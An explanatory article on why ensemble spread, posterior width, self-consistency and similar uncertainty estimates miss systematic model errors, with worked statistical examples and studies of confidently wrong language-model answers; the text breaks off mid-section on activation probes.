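# How to detect systematic model errors that uncertainty estimates miss

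## What is a systematic error, and what does an uncertainty estimate measure?

A predictive model is a program that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray or a question in English, into an answer, such as a diagnosis or a sentence. Developers usually build one by training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit many examples. Many models also give a confidence score with each answer, which people use to decide which answers to check. This process misses errors made with high confidence. If those errors are also always in the same direction, averaging over more answers does not remove them. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the science of measurement and is older than machine learning.

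### Random and systematic error

Suppose a scale reads 2 grams too high. Its readings also scatter, with a standard deviation of 4 grams around their own average. Someone puts a 50-gram object on it and gets 55, then 49, then 53. Over many readings the average settles at 52. The reading of 55 is wrong by 5 grams, of which 3 are random error (the distance from the instrument's long-run average) and 2 are systematic error (the distance of that average from the true weight). The US standards institute, NIST (1994), defines the two terms this way, taking the average over an infinite number of repetitions with the same procedure, observer, instrument and place. For a reading *x*, a long-run average *m* and a true value *t*:

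*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Averaging more readings reduces only the random part of the error. The usual 95% interval for the average of *n* readings extends about 2 × 4/√*n* grams to each side. With 4 readings, it runs from roughly 48 to 56 grams and contains the true weight. With 100 readings, it runs from 51.2 to 52.8 grams and no longer contains the true weight. With 10,000 readings, it narrows to 52 ± 0.08 grams and still excludes the true weight.

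A systematic error can be constant or vary in a predictable manner, according to the international vocabulary of measurement maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). For example, a scale might read 2 grams high in a cold room and 3 grams high in a warm one. Similarly, a trained model might make an error only for certain inputs, such as photographs taken at night.

What changes between repetitions also matters. If a laboratory weighs the object on twenty scales from different makers, each scale's offset becomes part of the scatter, and averaging helps to the extent that the offsets cancel. If all twenty scales have the same fault because they came from the same factory, averaging doesn't reduce the error that fault causes.

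Such an error can last for years. The OPERA detector in Italy timed neutrinos sent from CERN, and in 2011 its data seemed to show them travelling faster than light. A badly connected cable was delaying a timing signal by 73 nanoseconds. According to *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013), the fault appeared in August 2008 and stayed stable until the end of 2011, affecting all the data from 2009 to 2011. A constant delay doesn't add to the scatter of the measurements, but this one did show up in a comparison with a second detector, LVD. Some cosmic-ray particles passed through OPERA and then LVD, and the time difference between the two detectors shifted in 2008 and returned to its old value once the cable was properly connected.

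The corrected result, in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), was that the neutrinos' arrival time differed from light's by 0.6 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 3.0 nanoseconds. More neutrinos would have reduced the statistical uncertainty. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, describe it as normal that, while an experiment's design stays fixed, statistical uncertainty falls as data accumulate and systematic uncertainty does not change.

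### Uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty estimate is any number that a model or its training procedure gives for how unsure a prediction is. It may be a probability, an interval or a measure of spread. A prediction made with high confidence can still be wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test images that the classifier EfficientNet mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and the other as a stone wall with 88%.

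Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and the standard example is a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true relation between input and outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary. One prediction can involve both kinds of uncertainty. A weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a rough guess from little data.

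The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one measures. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome for a given input, and epistemic uncertainty as all other uncertainty. A die roll is random to someone who records only the result, but someone who could measure the die's starting position and every rotation could use mechanics to calculate the result exactly.

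Hüllermeier and Waegeman give "systematic" as another name for epistemic uncertainty, which they call reducible, whereas physicists think of systematic uncertainty as the part that more data does not reduce. Duarte and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction to two meanings of "more data", which can be more readings from the same experiment or a different kind of measurement that improves the model. NIST rightly recommends avoiding the phrase "systematic uncertainty", because errors can be systematic and uncertainties cannot. An error is a distance from the truth, and an uncertainty estimate is computed without knowing that distance.

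One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions disagree. For example, five networks trained on the same house sales, but from different random starting parameters, might all value a flat at between 298,000 and 302,000 euros. The uncertainty estimate would be low because the predictions are close together, even if the flat later sells for a very different price.

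Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it rains on 80% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of forecasts, and it can fail when the collection changes. Duarte and colleagues note that a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes gives wrong probabilities where one class is rare. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error. With equal numbers, a score of 90% means that the input is nine times as likely to occur in the predicted class as in the other. If that class makes up 1% of real cases, and its members look the same as before, the correct probability is about 8%.

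### Testing a model against labels

To find out whether answers are right, one needs something to compare them with. A reference label is the answer that an evaluation counts as correct, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan, and it may itself be wrong. Held-out validation tests a model on labelled data that played no part in its training: from 10,000 labelled photographs, a developer might train on 8,000 and measure accuracy on the other 2,000. (In machine learning "validation data" often has a narrower sense, the portion that developers use for choosing between versions of a model, with a separate test set for the final measurement.)

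The result holds for cases like those in the test, and conditions may change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Duarte and colleagues describe a classifier that is trained to distinguish cats from dogs in well-lit studio pictures and then used on pictures taken in a dim room with a scratched lens. The correct labels stay the same, but the classifier's error rate will differ. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. For example, the most likely cause of the same cough and fever was different in April 2020 than in April 2019.

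### Four sources of systematic error

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve will be too high in some stretches and too low in others, however many data points there are. Gruber and colleagues reject the view, found in part of the literature, that large neural networks can ignore this problem because they can approximate almost any function. They object that this view assumes every relevant feature is available and measured without error, which is false in many applications.

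The training procedure can have the same effect even when the model could in principle fit the true pattern. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call this estimation bias and attribute it to finite data and to regularisation, the constraints that developers add to training to keep a model from fitting noise. For example, a penalty on abrupt changes tends to flatten a real, sharp peak in every training run, so averaging over runs does not remove the error.

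Training data may also fail to represent the cases a model is used on. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled pictures. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on them did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from Pakistan or India. Data collection can create such gaps without anyone noticing. For example, a dataset gathered through a smartphone app will contain too few older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone.

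Gaps of this sort can also mislead a model, because unrepresentative data may contain spurious correlations, which hold in the dataset but not in the world (*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, 2025). A model that relies on one has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason. Suppose one hospital supplies most of the pneumonia cases and prints its own marker on every X-ray. A model can then score well by detecting the marker. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use.

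Finally, the reference labels may measure the wrong thing. Developers often want to predict something that nobody has recorded, so they train on a proxy. Suresh and Guttag mention arrests as a proxy for crime, and prescriptions of pain medication as a proxy for pain. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will be wrong about crime wherever police make arrests unevenly.

How to fix a systematic error depends on its source, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two hypothetical engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds many more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague's system rates women as unsuitable for jobs more often than men. He collects more applications from women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

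Suresh and Guttag's own list is longer because it covers harm as well as error. It includes an image search for "CEO" that accurately reflects a world in which women head 5% of the largest American companies. Whether that is acceptable is a question about values, and comparing the results with correct labels will not reveal a mistake.

### Why detection needs outside information

A 50-gram object on a scale that reads 2 grams high produces the same readings, with the same scatter, as a 52-gram object on an accurate scale. Calculations on those readings alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but weighing a standard weight on the same scale can reveal the error.

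The same argument applies to models. Suppose a model gives the same diagnoses with the same confidence for the same scans in two clinics, but the diagnoses are right in one clinic and a group of them is wrong in the other. Every quantity computed from the model's outputs is identical in both clinics, so detecting a confident error requires information that the model's own estimate did not use. Jiménez and colleagues make the same point about estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which are computed without access to the true relation. They recommend assessing a model's bias separately, through held-out validation or domain expertise.

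The outside information also has to differ from the training data in a way that would reveal the error. Held-out points from the same curve will expose the badly fitting straight line. But held-out X-rays from the same hospitals carry the same marker, so a model that relies on it still passes the test. Similarly, a model of arrests will match held-out arrest records. If the training pictures contain almost no Indian weddings, a random tenth of the same collection will contain almost none either.

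### Existence, location and size

People speak of "finding" an error when they may mean three different tasks, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The easiest thing to learn is that some error exists. If two scales consistently differ by 2 grams, at least one is off, though the difference alone does not show which. One confident mistake by a model is not enough to show a systematic error, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong on about one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. Among 100 such answers, we would expect about 5 mistakes, give or take 2, so 15 would be hard to explain by chance.

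Locating an error means finding the inputs or component responsible. The comparison with LVD could date OPERA's fault, but tracing it to one cable required checking the signal path. For the model with 15 mistakes in 100 answers, sorting the answers into ten subgroups of ten would not reliably show where the model does worst. Even if every subgroup had the same true error rate of 15%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one contained four or more mistakes. Locating the fault requires more labeled answers or a good idea of where to look.

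Measuring the size of a systematic error requires a trustworthy reference and many cases. NIST's *Bias*, an entry in a lexicon for forensic science, describes the estimate as the difference between the mean of several measurements and a known "true" value. Pinning down a subgroup's error rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 labelled cases from that subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 5% of all inputs and nobody can identify its members beforehand, that means labelling about 6,500 cases at random. Someone who knows the size of the error can subtract it from later results, as the owner of the scale would subtract 2 grams. NIST cautions that such a correction is never complete, because nobody knows the systematic error perfectly. For example, if the standard weight is off by a tenth of a gram, every corrected reading will be too.

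## Why do uncertainty estimates miss systematic errors?

For models that predict a number, such as a price, the usual measure of error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Its expected value is the sum of the noise in the outcome, the square of the systematic error, and the variance between training runs. The common estimates of epistemic uncertainty measure only this variance, and often only part of it.

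### Noise, bias and variance

Consider a single input, such as one particular flat. Its outcome is *y* = *f* + *e*, where *f* is the true average outcome for inputs like this one and *e* is noise with mean zero and variance *σ*². A training run produces a prediction *g*. Another run, with a fresh sample of data and different random starting parameters, would produce a different *g*. Let *m* be the average of *g* over all such runs. The error is then

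*y* − *g* = *e* + (*f* − *m*) + (*m* − *g*)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms. The cross terms average out to zero, because *e* and *m* − *g* both have mean zero and are independent of each other, while *f* − *m* is a constant. That leaves

E[(*y* − *g*)²] = *σ*² + (*f* − *m*)² + E[(*g* − *m*)²]

or noise plus squared bias plus variance.

The spread of an ensemble is the average squared distance of its members' predictions from their own mean, so it estimates the variance. The true value *f* does not enter the calculation. Take the five networks that valued a flat at between 298,000 and 302,000 euros. If similar flats sell for 350,000 euros on average, the networks have a bias of about 50,000 euros and a spread of about 2,000. Adding 50,000 euros to every prediction would remove the bias and leave the spread exactly as it was. (Repeated answers from one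 language model have a similar limit, since they all come from the same parameters.)

An ordinary ensemble doesn't capture all of the variance either. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- approximation error, the distance between the truth and the best that any parameter setting can do;
- estimation bias, which comes from finite data and regularisation;
- data uncertainty, the change in predictions that another training sample would bring;
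- procedural uncertainty, the change that comes from random starting parameters and the order of the examples;
- distributional uncertainty, which arises when the cases in use differ from the training data.

In the formula above, the bias consists of approximation error and estimation bias, and the variance consists of data and procedural uncertainty. The members of an ordinary ensemble all learn from the same dataset, so the spread of their predictions reflects only procedural uncertainty.

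To measure the gap, Jiménez and colleagues split 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The resulting 500 networks differed in both training data and starting parameters. Their predictions of the logarithm of a trip's duration had an average variance of 0.0129. An ordinary ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had an average variance of 0.0083, about two thirds as much, and most of the difference was data uncertainty.

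### An experiment with a known answer

On real data nobody knows *f*, so Jiménez and colleagues also invented a problem in which they did. Inputs *x* lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

*y* = sin(1 / (5(*x* + 0.16)³)) + noise, where the noise has variance *x*⁴

On the left, below *x* = 0.4, the curve swings up and down more than seven times with almost no noise. On the right, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. A good method should therefore give high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty on the left, and the reverse on the right.

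Each of the ten networks in the ensemble output both a prediction and an estimate of the noise variance. On the left, regularisation kept the networks from following the swings, and all ten smoothed over them similarly. The ensemble's epistemic estimate was therefore low there despite the wrong predictions, while its aleatoric estimate was high even though the true noise was close to zero. Anyone using these estimates to decide where to collect more data would conclude that more data from the left side would help little.

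The inflated noise estimate follows from the way such networks learn. For each training example, the algorithm tries to make this quantity small:

(*y* − *g*)² / (2*v*) + ½ log *v*

Here *v* is the network's estimate of the noise variance. The first term punishes a *v* that is too small for the errors, and the second punishes a *v* that is too large. Now fix the prediction *g* and average over the possible outcomes. The average of (*y* − *g*)² is *R* = *σ*² + (*f* − *g*)², so the algorithm is minimising *R*/(2*v*) + ½ log *v*. The derivative with respect to *v* is −*R*/(2*v*²) + 1/(2*v*), which is zero when *v* = *R*. The fitted noise variance is therefore

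*v* = *σ*² + (*f* − *g*)²

which is the true noise plus the squared bias (when *g* varies little between runs). With a noise standard deviation of 3 and a bias of 4, the network arrives at a noise standard deviation of 5.

In that case the total uncertainty is large enough. An interval of 1.96 × 5 on each side of the prediction would contain about 97% of outcomes. The numbers are misleading because the part treated as chance includes an error that a better model could remove. But *v* accounts for a bias only if the bias causes errors on the training data. A network that has learned to detect a hospital's marker has small errors on its training X-rays, and so does one trained on labels that are all wrong in the same direction. In both cases *v* is small too, so the total uncertainty is far too low.

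Averaged over the test points, the ensemble trained on 100 examples had a bias of 0.147 and an epistemic variance of 0.007 (a standard deviation of about 0.08). Training on 500 examples reduced the bias to 0.100 and the standard deviation to about 0.06, but the bias was still larger.

Not all of the other methods that Jiménez and colleagues tried behaved like this. Of the eight, two approximations to Bayesian inference (Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation) gave epistemic variances of 2.1 and 4.2 with 100 examples, far too high for their biases of 0.18 and 0.13. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the pattern at all. They recommend treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. That is sensible for ensembles, but their table shows that the bound doesn't hold for every method.

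In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) give an example in which extra data makes an uncertainty estimate worse. They fitted a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole curves, to points with a gap in the middle. Its uncertainty band in the gap was too narrow to contain the true curve. After they added five more points, the band shrank to almost nothing everywhere, so it no longer indicated that the gap needed exploring. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should mean the excess of a model's expected error over the noise, which for squared error is exactly (*f* − *g*)². Estimating this excess requires observed errors, which they train a second model to predict.

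### Bayesian models with no correct setting

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every setting of the model's parameters, and updates these probabilities as data come in. The result is the posterior, whose spread is a common uncertainty estimate. The update assumes that one of the settings is correct.

Suppose a model allows for only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 40% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time, and considers them equally likely at first. The real coin is fair. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of the 40% coin are

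(0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ × (0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ ≈ 794 to 1

The posterior gives the 40% coin a probability of 99.9%. With 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, the odds in its favor rise to about 10²⁹ to 1. The posterior only compares the two settings, so it can strongly favor the less wrong one even though both are wrong.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a general measure of how wrong a setting is. It is the average of log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the true probability of what happened and *q* is the probability under that setting. It is 0.020 for the 40% coin and 0.087 for the 70% coin. On average, each toss adds the difference, 0.067, to the log odds in favor of the 40% coin. With enough data, any fixed difference, however small, will therefore bring the probability of the less wrong setting close to 1.

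Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up within a fixed set of settings, but it need not converge if the set contains more than one. Suppose a model allows only two coins, which land heads 40% and 60% of the time, and the real coin is fair, so it is equally far from both. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, and the odds will be about 10¹⁷ to 1 for the coin biased towards the more frequent result. Later tosses can reverse the difference, and the odds will then favour the other coin just as strongly.

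Most models have parameters that vary smoothly. For these models, *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best-fitting setting, and that its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. As *n* grows, the best-fitting setting approaches the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

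When a model is misspecified, the spread of its posterior may not even measure random error correctly. Suppose a model assumes that observations have a standard deviation of 1, when the real figure is *σ*. With *n* observations, the model's 95% interval for the mean extends 1.96/√*n* to each side, but a correct one would extend 1.96*σ*/√*n*. If *σ* is 3, the model's interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time. If *σ* is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be.

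### Large samples with a small bias

A biased survey settles on a wrong value, as the faulty scale did. Suppose half of a population would answer yes to a question, but 11.3% of that half respond to the survey and only 10% of the other half do. On average, 53% of the answers will be yes. With *n* answers, the standard 95% interval has a half-width of 1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47/*n*).

| Answers | Half-width of the interval | How often it contains the true 50% |
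|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 91% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | almost never |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | almost never |

With 100 answers, the interval works tolerably because it is usually wide enough to contain the true value despite the bias. The formula for its half-width does not depend on who chose to respond.

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, published in *Nature*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys from 2021 with the official count of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The Delphi-Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week, and by May it was overestimating uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 responses per wave and was 14 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos panel had only about 1,000, yet its intervals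 contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Late reports led to revisions of the official count, but an error of a few points would not explain a gap of 17.

For a simple random sample of 250,000 people, the 95% interval would be about ±0.2 points. A random sample of about eight people would typically have an error of 17 points. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), the preprint of the same study, also gives an effective sample size below 10.

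Bradley and colleagues explain how so many responses can be worth so little with a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. For a plain average of the answers,

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *s*

where *N* is the size of the population, *n* the number of respondents, *s* the standard deviation of the answer across the population, and *ρ* the correlation between responding and having been vaccinated. The United States has roughly 255 million adults, about 60% of whom had had a first dose by then. That makes the square root about 32 and *s* about 0.49, so a correlation of just 0.011 is enough to produce an error of 17 points. Hardly anyone would notice a correlation of that size in other contexts. In a simple random sample, though, *ρ* is typically about 1/√*N*, or 0.00006.

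The comparison shows that a narrow interval was no evidence of accuracy, and that detecting the error required the official count. It doesn't prove that small surveys are better, because the three surveys differed in more than size. Axios-Ipsos also recruited its respondents more carefully.

### Averages over groups

A calibration check compares predictions with real outcomes, so it can find errors that an ensemble's spread cannot. But it averages over many cases, so errors in different groups can cancel. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 70% chance of recovery, and 700 of them recover. The model looks perfectly calibrated. But if 450 of the 500 young patients recover (90%) and only 250 of the 500 older patients do (50%), the model's estimate is 20 points too low for the young patients and 20 points too high for the older ones. Checking calibration within each age group would reveal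 this, provided that someone thinks to split the patients by age.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness, although its guarantee is unusually strong. The method produces a set or range of answers instead of a single one. In a simple version for flat prices, a developer runs a finished model on 1,000 flats that have known sale prices and played no part in its training. She sorts the 1,000 errors by size and takes the 901st smallest. She then quotes each new price as the model's prediction plus or minus that amount. If the new flats come from the same population as the 1,000, the range will contain the sale price at least 90% of the time on average. Jiménez and colleagues note that guarantees of this kind hold for any model and any sample size.

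This method does respond to bias. If the model's estimates are always 50,000 euros too low, the errors on the 1,000 flats are large and the range widens to match. But it widens equally for every property, and the 90% is an average over all of them. Suppose nine tenths of the properties are ordinary flats, whose prices fall within the range 95% of the time, and one tenth are houseboats, whose prices do so only 45% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, even though the range misses the price of most houseboats.

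### Would a more flexible model help?

Gruber and colleagues reject the argument, based on the universal approximation theorem, that misspecification can be ignored in large neural networks. Jiménez and colleagues largely accept that approximation error disappears in such networks, so they focus on estimation bias, which remains.

Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, point out that the theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. The network may also need an impractically large number of units. Lahlou and colleagues add that limited computing time, early stopping and the training algorithm's bias toward certain solutions all restrict which functions a network can reach. Having many parameters does not by itself ensure that a model includes the truth, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended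 the Bayesian analysis of misspecified posteriors to models with infinitely many parameters.

Regularising a flexible network can also improve its predictions while making its uncertainty estimate too optimistic. Suppose the right prediction is 10, and training without regularisation gives predictions that are correct on average with a variance of 16. A penalty that shrinks every prediction by 20% reduces the variance to 10.24 and introduces a bias of 2, or 4 when squared. The expected squared error, leaving out noise, falls from 16 to 14.24, so the penalty is worth using. But the spread of an ensemble would suggest an error of only 10.24, because it leaves out the bias.

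A more flexible predictor may not help if the model assumes the wrong noise distribution. Kato and colleagues describe a self-driving car at a fork in the road, where drivers in the training data went left or right. If the model assumes that outcomes follow a single bell curve, its best prediction is the average of the two, which takes the car between the lanes. A network with unlimited capacity would only compute that average more precisely. An ensemble of such networks would agree on it, because they all make the same assumption.

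### Adding a term for the model's own error

Another reply comes from people who work with simulators, programs that calculate how a physical system behaves. They know their simulators are imperfect and can include that error in the statistical model. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) proposed treating an observation as the sum of the simulator's output at its best parameter values, a discrepancy, and noise. The discrepancy is an unknown function of the input, usually modeled as a Gaussian process, and is estimated from the data together with the simulator's parameters.

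Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tested this on a problem simple enough to see through. A machine turns effort *x* into work. The simulator assumes that work is *βx*, and the true efficiency *β* is 0.65. In reality friction takes a growing share, and the work done is 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*). O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of *β* that result from ignoring the discrepancy, with their standard deviations in brackets:

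| Observations | *x* from 0.1 to 2 | *x* from 0.1 to 4 | *x* from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

One estimate, 0.656, is close to the true value by luck. The others converge on wrong values, which differ for each range of *x*. With 91 observations at *x* between 2 and 6, the true efficiency is 17 standard deviations away from the estimate.

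O'Hagan's other example shows how badly such a model can extrapolate. An object heats up in a warm medium and then cools as the medium does. The simulator used 91 readings taken before the temperature peaked to predict a peak of 19.4 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the actual peak was 12.2 degrees.

Adding a discrepancy term to the machine's simulator partly helped. The posterior for *β* became much wider and no longer tightened around a wrong value as data accumulated, though it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions of the work done at *x* = 1.5, inside the range of the data, were correct and improved with more observations. More observations did not improve predictions at *x* = 6 when all the data lay below 4.

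O'Hagan explains that the data cannot separate the simulator's prediction from its discrepancy. At *x* = 2 the machine does 1.18 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 predicts 1.30, which fits if the discrepancy is −0.12, but an efficiency of 0.55 predicts 1.10, which fits just as well if the discrepancy is +0.08. The same is true at every other *x*, so even unlimited data would reveal only the sum of the prediction and the discrepancy. How the posterior splits that sum depends on the prior.

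Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they gave the discrepancy a realistic prior. In O'Hagan's version, the prior requires the discrepancy to be zero and flat at *x* = 0 and to be falling at 0.5 and 1.5. These conditions describe friction and come from knowledge of machines. Plumlee's *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (2017) instead proposes restricting the discrepancy to patterns that a small change in the simulator's parameters could not reproduce. This makes the answer unique, but by defining the parameter as the value that fits best. For the machine with data between 0.1 and 4, that would be about 0.565.

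A discrepancy term therefore works best when people already know something about how the model fails. An engineer can often say that friction grows with effort, but it is much harder to specify in advance how the errors of a network that reads X-rays will vary from scan to scan.

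## Can repeated answers or a second model expose a confident error?

Most people cannot afford to train five large language models to see whether they disagree, so they ask one model the same question many times or compare its answer with that of a model from another developer. Repeated answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, but a second model can if it does not make the same error.

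### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The same question can therefore lead to different answers. Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. If 40 of 50 sampled answers are option B, the self-consistency is 80%. Researchers first used repeated sampling to improve accuracy by returning the most common answer, and later began to use self-consistency as a confidence score.

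Counting matches works for multiple-choice questions, but in free text "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the samples by meaning first. A separate language model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, where *pᵢ* is the share of samples in group *i*, the entropy is

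*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten answers are Canberra, its share is 1 and the entropy is zero, because log 1 = 0. If all ten are Sydney, the entropy is also zero. Self-consistency is 100% in both cases too, because neither formula takes the correct answer into account.

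Drawing more samples doesn't expose a confident error, because the share of samples with each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. Majority voting can increase the error rate. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with 60% probability and the right one with 40%, a single sample is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority of 50 samples is wrong about 90% of the time.

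### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A wrong answer that a language model presents as fact is often called a hallucination. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for hallucinations that a model gave with high certainty. They selected trivia questions that the model answered correctly and consistently when asked plainly, so missing knowledge could not explain a later wrong answer. They then put the same questions inside longer prompts. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In another, which contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes, two students called Alice and Bob are preparing for a test.

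They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Even so, 10% to 40% of the wrong answers were classed as certain, depending on the model and the measure.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the same questions produced high-probability errors under both prompts more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues found that, of all the questions that produced such an error under either prompt, 27% did so under both, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. The models they tested date from 2024 and had 7 to 27 billion parameters, so they are old and small by today's standards. Within that range, size did not help. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma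 2 was at least as certain of its hallucinations as the 9-billion-parameter version. Further training to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20% of the original Mistral model's hallucinations had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's had a probability of 0.9 or more.

Repeating the same prompt would not expose such an error, but rewording the question might, because the model gives the right answer when asked plainly. A falsehood learned from training data is harder to catch, since it may come back in every wording. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, distinguishes the two cases. It sorts hallucinations by whether the model can produce the right answer and whether its certainty is high, and again finds many where both are true (9% to 43%). To check the first distinction, the researchers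 modified the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, to push them towards correct answers. This reduced hallucinations by up to 22% where a model had shown that it could give the right answer, and by less than 8% where it had not.

### Agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited 265,000 sampled answers from larger models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course ran three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on two sets of hard questions, drawing 50 answers to each question. One set was GPQA Diamond, whose graduate-level questions have four options each. The results on GPQA were as follows.

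| Model | Majority answer right | Agreement of 80% or more | Majority wrong despite such agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% of results | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1 model agreed with itself most often but was no more accurate than the mini version. Accepting only its high-agreement answers would have raised accuracy from 48% to just 52%. Agreement was still positively correlated with correctness for every model on both sets, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Stopping as soon as the answers agreed also required 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate. But a rule that accepts every answer with 80% agreement would let through many wrong ones.

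On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result, even though they had written their own prompts. Some of these answers may be correct and the answer key wrong, and nobody recorded which version of the model each participant had used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions, holding the model versions fixed. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1 mini, at equal accuracy.

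Ding also shuffled the options on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and the mini version's for 35%. Part of the agreement between repeated answers therefore came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Fifty repetitions in the same order cannot reveal this preference. Shuffling can, without labels or a second model, but it would not reveal a mistaken belief about chemistry.

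GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models are far better at such questions. A smaller check sampled ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions from three more recent Claude models from Anthropic. For Opus 4.7, the largest, at least 80% of the answers agreed on 42 of the questions (88%), but the model was wrong on about 15 of those 42 (36%). With so few questions, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Sonnet 4.6, the mid-sized model, was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers.

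### Using the model's internal activations

Two answers with zero entropy can still come from different internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict whether an answer is wrong. If *h* is the list of activations, a linear probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

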